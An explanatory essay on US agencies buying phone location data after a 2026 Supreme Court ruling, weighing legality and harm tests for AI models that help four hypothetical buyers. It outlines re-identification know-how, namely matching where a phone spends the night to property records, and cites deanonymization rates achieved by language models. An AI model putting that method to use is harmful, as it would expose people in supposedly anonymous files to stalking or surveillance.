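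They then need to show that no statute forbids the sale. With some exceptions, the Stored Communications Act bars phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. But it lets them give records other than message contents to private buyers, and it generally doesn't cover brokers. So a broker can sell Reyes's records to the FBI, though a phone company can't simply do so. McKenna (2023), in *Why US agencies buy personal info and what it means*, writes that the law largely doesn't address such purchases.

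The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) adopted this theory in a January 2021 memo to Congress, saying it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data for intelligence. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* says this is still the government's position. *Carpenter* gives that position some support, because the official summary, reproduced by FindLaw, calls the decision narrow and says it did not consider collection techniques "involving foreign affairs or national security".

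### The argument that a purchase is still a search

The *Chatrie* majority wrote in one place that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records, which helps the agencies because that word would not cover a purchase. Elsewhere it used "access" and "acquire", which are broader and would. It also wrote that people who use their phones in ordinary ways do not share information that can then be "freely passed on to the government", and a broker passes on Reyes's movements when it sells them to an agency.

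The majority also worried more about the power to choose any two hours from a nearly complete record than about the two hours in the case. An agency that subscribes to a broker's search tool has a similar power, although records from apps are usually less complete than Google's were.

Justice Alito, who dissented, thought the ruling required a warrant whenever police "access any cell-phone location information from a third party". Read literally, that includes buying the information, but dissenting judges have a reason to describe a ruling they dislike as broad. The justices did not discuss purchases in any of the five opinions.

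Some scholars had already rejected the agencies' theory. *When the Government Buys Sensitive Personal Data* (Tokson, 2023) concluded that such purchases probably violate the Fourth Amendment. *Stoner v. California* (1964) shows why they might. The Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, because the right to privacy belonged to the guest. Paying the clerk would not have made the search lawful. If the privacy of Reyes's movements belongs to Reyes, the broker's willingness to sell should not matter either.

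The agencies' best answer is that brokers have already sold the records to many customers, whereas the clerk had not opened the room to everyone who paid. Police may usually look at something that a private party has already examined and shown them. The agencies can add that nobody reasonably expects privacy in something on open sale. But this argument would let companies abolish a constitutional right by selling enough data. It is also hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, where the majority protected Google's users even though Google had told them it might share their data with law enforcement. A court could still distinguish the two situations, since Google was not selling people's location histories to anyone who wanted to buy them.

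Justice Gorsuch reached the same result as the majority by treating the location history as Chatrie's property, which Google was looking after. He compared this to handing car keys to a valet. On that view, a broker that sells records without the owner's permission is like a valet who sells the car. An app would be in a stronger position if its users had really agreed to the sale, so whether a sale is legitimate might depend on each app's terms.

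Critics probably have the better argument about phone locations since *Chatrie*, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether agencies can lawfully buy them. A model asked about such a purchase could accurately report only that agencies think it is lawful and that the question is open. Legality is therefore a poor test of whether the model should help.

### What agencies are known to have bought

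In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to phone location data. The sources included a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide, according to Just Security, and other apps with millions of American users. The command said it used the data to support missions overseas.

The DIA disclosed in a 2021 memo that it bought smartphone location data in bulk, including data from phones in the United States. It kept the American records in a separate database that staff needed special permission to search, and it had given permission five times in two and a half years. This practice is much stricter than the agency's legal theory requires, and the agency could relax it without asking a court.

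Several branches of the military have bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. Most such records show which computers connected to each other and when, but Just Security reports that this database sometimes includes people's browsing history and the contents of their messages. In a letter that became public in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged that it also bought internet-traffic records, some of them purely domestic. It said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

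The FBI's position has changed. In March 2023 its then director told the Senate that the Bureau had once bought location data for a national security pilot project but no longer did. On 18 March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the Bureau "uses all tools", according to FedScoop (2026), and confirmed that it was paying for data. Uren (2026) quotes Patel's view, given three months before *Chatrie*, that the purchases complied with the Constitution and with federal law on electronic communications.

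The ACLU obtained internal records on immigration enforcement, which show that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used data from a broker called Venntel to track phones to places "of law enforcement interest" and to monitor travel patterns. Venntel told Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that its data had helped trace one device through several places in the United States and Mexico. Secret Service emails discussed finding phones near popular border crossings and looking up where they had been for months beforehand.

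In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that all three agencies had failed to follow privacy rules when they bought such data. One employee had used it to track co-workers with no investigative purpose. Immigration agencies have since begun using many kinds of data besides phone locations. The Cato Institute's *The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data* lists airline passenger records, insurance claims and medical bills among the data that federal agents can now buy or search.

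### The intelligence agencies' own rules

A panel of advisers reported to the Director of National Intelligence on these purchases in January 2022, and the report became public in June 2023. The panel thought commercial data was valuable for intelligence, but warned that it now covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person for a stated reason. It noted that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had produced the same result. One of its main recommendations was that agencies catalogue what they were buying.

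ODNI responded by releasing a policy framework on 8 May 2024, according to Intelligence Community News. The framework calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data, but Just Security points out that it does not name even location tracking as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount of information about activities that reveal someone's "pattern of life" over an extended period.

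Suppose an agency buys six weeks of records from 30,000 American phones. Its lawyers could decide that this is a substantial volume and restrict access to a few trained analysts, while another agency's lawyers could decide that advertising IDs don't identify anyone and that six weeks is not an extended period. The framework lists useful safeguards, such as writing justifications and deleting information about US persons, but the agency also chooses which ones it needs. A model told to follow the framework would therefore be following that agency's choices.

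The rules may have changed since. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* reports that a later signed policy replaced the framework and that ODNI amended it in February 2025. The new policy covers approval and safeguards and requires regular reports.

ODNI published the first of its public reports in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, calls it short but useful, with new figures on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy and some information on how they use it and what it costs. He argues that the report widened the transparency gap between those agencies and federal law enforcement, and that Congress should require law enforcement to disclose what data it buys and how it uses it. Only the FBI's intelligence arm belongs to the intelligence community, so the FBI is on both sides of the gap. For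 now, much of what the public knows about purchases by police and immigration agencies comes from senators' questions, journalists and lawsuits.

### The case for buying

Patel told the Senate that bought data "has led to some valuable intelligence for us". He gave no example in that answer, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that purchased phone location data had helped investigators find a drug tunnel from Mexico to a closed fast-food restaurant in Arizona. The police account of the arrest mentioned a traffic stop but not the phone data. A defendant who read only that account could not have challenged how investigators got the data.

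Agencies also point out that others can buy the same records. They argue that it would be odd to bar an analyst from using the data to find a terrorist when a company can use it to sell umbrellas. Foreign intelligence services could also use it to learn which phones visit American bases. A 2024 statute and a 2025 Justice Department rule have weakened this part of the argument by restricting sales of such data to China, Russia and a few other countries. But those limits don't apply to most of the world, and they are hard to enforce once brokers resell to each other.

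The practical case for buying data is strongest when police have no suspect. An investigator who knows only where and when a robbery took place may have no other way to find witnesses. Google was the only company known to answer warrants for data on every phone in an area. It can no longer do so because it began storing location histories on users' own phones in July 2025, which leaves bought data as one of the few substitutes.

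Even so, the government differs from other customers. An agency that misreads Reyes's movements can question her at the border or put her on a watchlist, while an advertiser that makes the same mistake wastes some money on advertisements.

### What a file without names reveals

Critics mainly argue, as Amodei did in explaining Anthropic's limit, that harmless records become revealing when someone combines them. EPIC's *Join Comment Regarding OMB’s Request for Information* objects that police and intelligence agencies use bought data to get around the Fourth Amendment and Congress's privacy laws. Courts have accepted parts of the argument about combining records. The Congressional Research Service describes a ruling that Baltimore police could not film most of the city from the air for 12 hours a day without a warrant. In another case, a federal appeals court allowed footage from a pole camera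 but warned that adding facial recognition or AI could raise new constitutional concerns.

Removing names does little to protect people in a location file. For *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave only the hour and the nearest phone mast, but four random points were enough to single out 95% of the people, and two were enough for more than half. The researchers did not attach names to anyone, but they showed that somebody who already knew four places a person had been, perhaps from social media posts, could usually find that person's whole record.

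Journalists have identified people from phone data without needing a warrant, a government job or a language model. In 2019 The New York Times obtained a file with 50 billion location records from 12 million American phones and identified several of the owners from their homes and workplaces. In 2021 a Catholic newsletter used commercial data linked to the dating app Grindr to expose a senior American priest, who resigned.

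Language models extend this to text. Older systems mostly linked files that shared an identifier, such as a phone number. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues gave models posts that people had written under pseudonyms on a technology forum, removed the obvious identifiers, and asked the models to find the same people's LinkedIn profiles. In the paper's best result, the models found 68% of the true matches, and nine out of ten of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. Staab and colleagues reported in *Beyond Memorization* (2023) that models could guess facts such as a Reddit user's city, age or income from ordinary posts with up to 85% accuracy.

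These experiments used text, not location files, and people who post a lot are easier to identify. The experiments matter here because agencies buy many kinds of data. A model could get a home address from a location file, a name from property records and political opinions from an anonymous account. Just Security adds that an analyst can also start with a characteristic and ask who in the data is likely to join a protest against ICE.

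Some of the answers will be wrong. Even at the setting Lermen and colleagues reported, one proposed match in ten was a mistake, so a list of 5,000 names would include about 500 wrong ones. A study cited in Just Security found that five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. An analyst may also be more afraid of being blamed for ignoring a warning than for acting on a false one.

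### One file and four buyers

Suppose a broker sells six weeks of location data from 30,000 phones in and around Great Falls, Montana, a small city next to an air force base that operates nuclear missiles. Four buyers each give the data to a model and ask who owns certain phones. In every case, the model would write a short program to find where each phone is at night, then match those places to property records.

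| Buyer | Request | Legality test | Harm test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketer | Home addresses of people who visited a fertility clinic | Probably help, if the apps obtained consent | Refuse the addresses, offer totals |
| Stalker | Where one woman's phone spends the night | Unclear, because it depends on intent | Refuse |
| City police | Phones on a bridge during a fatal hit-and-run | Refuse without a warrant or another legal ground | Probably help |
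| Military analyst | Phones seen near missile silos and earlier at a foreign military site | Probably help, under the agency's rules | Help with a short list for a person to check |

The marketer works for a rival clinic. Montana's consumer privacy law requires companies it covers to get consent before they process precise location data, and the broker will say that users consented when they tapped "allow" in the apps. The model can't check this. If it accepts the broker's assurance, it can conclude that the request is probably lawful, and the marketer gets the home addresses of people who may not have told their families about the treatment. A model that considered harm could instead report how many visitors came from each part of the city, which would be enough to decide where to put a billboard.

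Suppose a stalker knows where a woman works and asks an AI model to search a broker's location data for where the phone that sits at her desk all day goes at night. Federal law makes it a crime to put someone under surveillance with intent to harass or injure them, but he will not mention his intent and may say he is a marketer. A legality test is then hard to apply, but a harm test can use the request itself, because a marketer has no need to know where one particular woman sleeps.

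For police requests, the harm test is more permissive than the legality test. After a driver kills a cyclist on a bridge, for example, detectives might want to know which phones crossed it in a certain ten minutes. The search would affect few people and might find the driver. But in 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its government agencies from buying such sensitive data unless they have a warrant or another ground listed in the law, such as the owner's consent. A model that considered only harm would help Montana police avoid a rule that elected legislators wrote for this situation. An FBI agent in Montana could make the same request without breaking that law, because it does not bind federal agencies.

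The analyst works in counterintelligence and suspects that someone is scouting the missile silos for a foreign government. This is ordinary work under Executive Order 12333, and a short list of phones for a person to check seems reasonable under either test. Suppose the analyst then asks which of the phones' owners also attended an anti-nuclear rally. If the agency's lawyers accept a counterintelligence purpose, a legality test based on their judgment allows this too. A harm test should rule it out, because attending a rally is weak evidence of spying and the list would be useful for intimidating protesters. The developer's terms could also matter, since OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract restricts deliberate tracking of US persons with bought data and Anthropic's limit covers mass surveillance of Americans.

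The two tests therefore give different results. Judging by legality would allow a harmful request from the marketer, and possibly the analyst's second request, but rule out a police request that may do more good than harm. A model could require every request to pass both tests, which would best protect the people in the file. The detectives would then have to find a lawful way to get the data, and the delay might let the driver escape.

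Defenders of a pure legality test would object that the developer decides what counts as "harm", so a company would again be overruling an elected government. This objection is weaker for bought data than for most surveillance, because here legality depends mainly on whether the seller was willing. Congress wrote its main law on electronic records in 1986, before this market existed, and has never decided that police should be able to buy records of everyone's movements.

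A narrower rule would answer part of the objection. When a government user brings bought data, the model could require a warrant or an emergency if the government would need a warrant to compel the same records from a company. The standard would come from the Supreme Court instead of the developer, and after *Chatrie* it would cover even short periods of phone location data. But the rule would go further than the courts, which have not extended *Chatrie* to purchases, and the Pentagon would see it as another private veto. It also would not help with the marketer or the stalker, who could not get a warrant, so the model would still need to consider harm for private users.

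### What the pending bills would change

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant or other legal order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, one of the pending bills to renew Section 702, would ban law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying sensitive information that would otherwise require a warrant, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Sources aren’t safe when surveillance is for sale*.

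A ban worded like this covers more data whenever the courts extend the warrant requirement. Before June 2026, an agency could have argued that it needed no warrant for records of two hours of someone's movements and could therefore keep buying them. *Chatrie* removed that argument for phone locations. Under such a ban, the FBI agent in Great Falls would be in much the same position as the city police. So would the military analyst, unless the final text made an exception for counterintelligence.

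The same wording would leave gaps where courts do not require a warrant. Justice Alito listed Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments as records that still fall under the third-party doctrine, and he noted that they can reveal as much about a person as location data. If he is right about the law, a ban based only on the warrant requirement would let agencies keep buying these records. A model could use a year of someone's payments to work out their religion, illnesses and who they live with.

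Neither bill would stop the marketer or the stalker, because both restrict what the government may buy. Protecting people from private buyers requires limits on the sale itself. Maryland has passed a law that bars the companies it covers from selling precise location and other sensitive data, even with the customer's consent.
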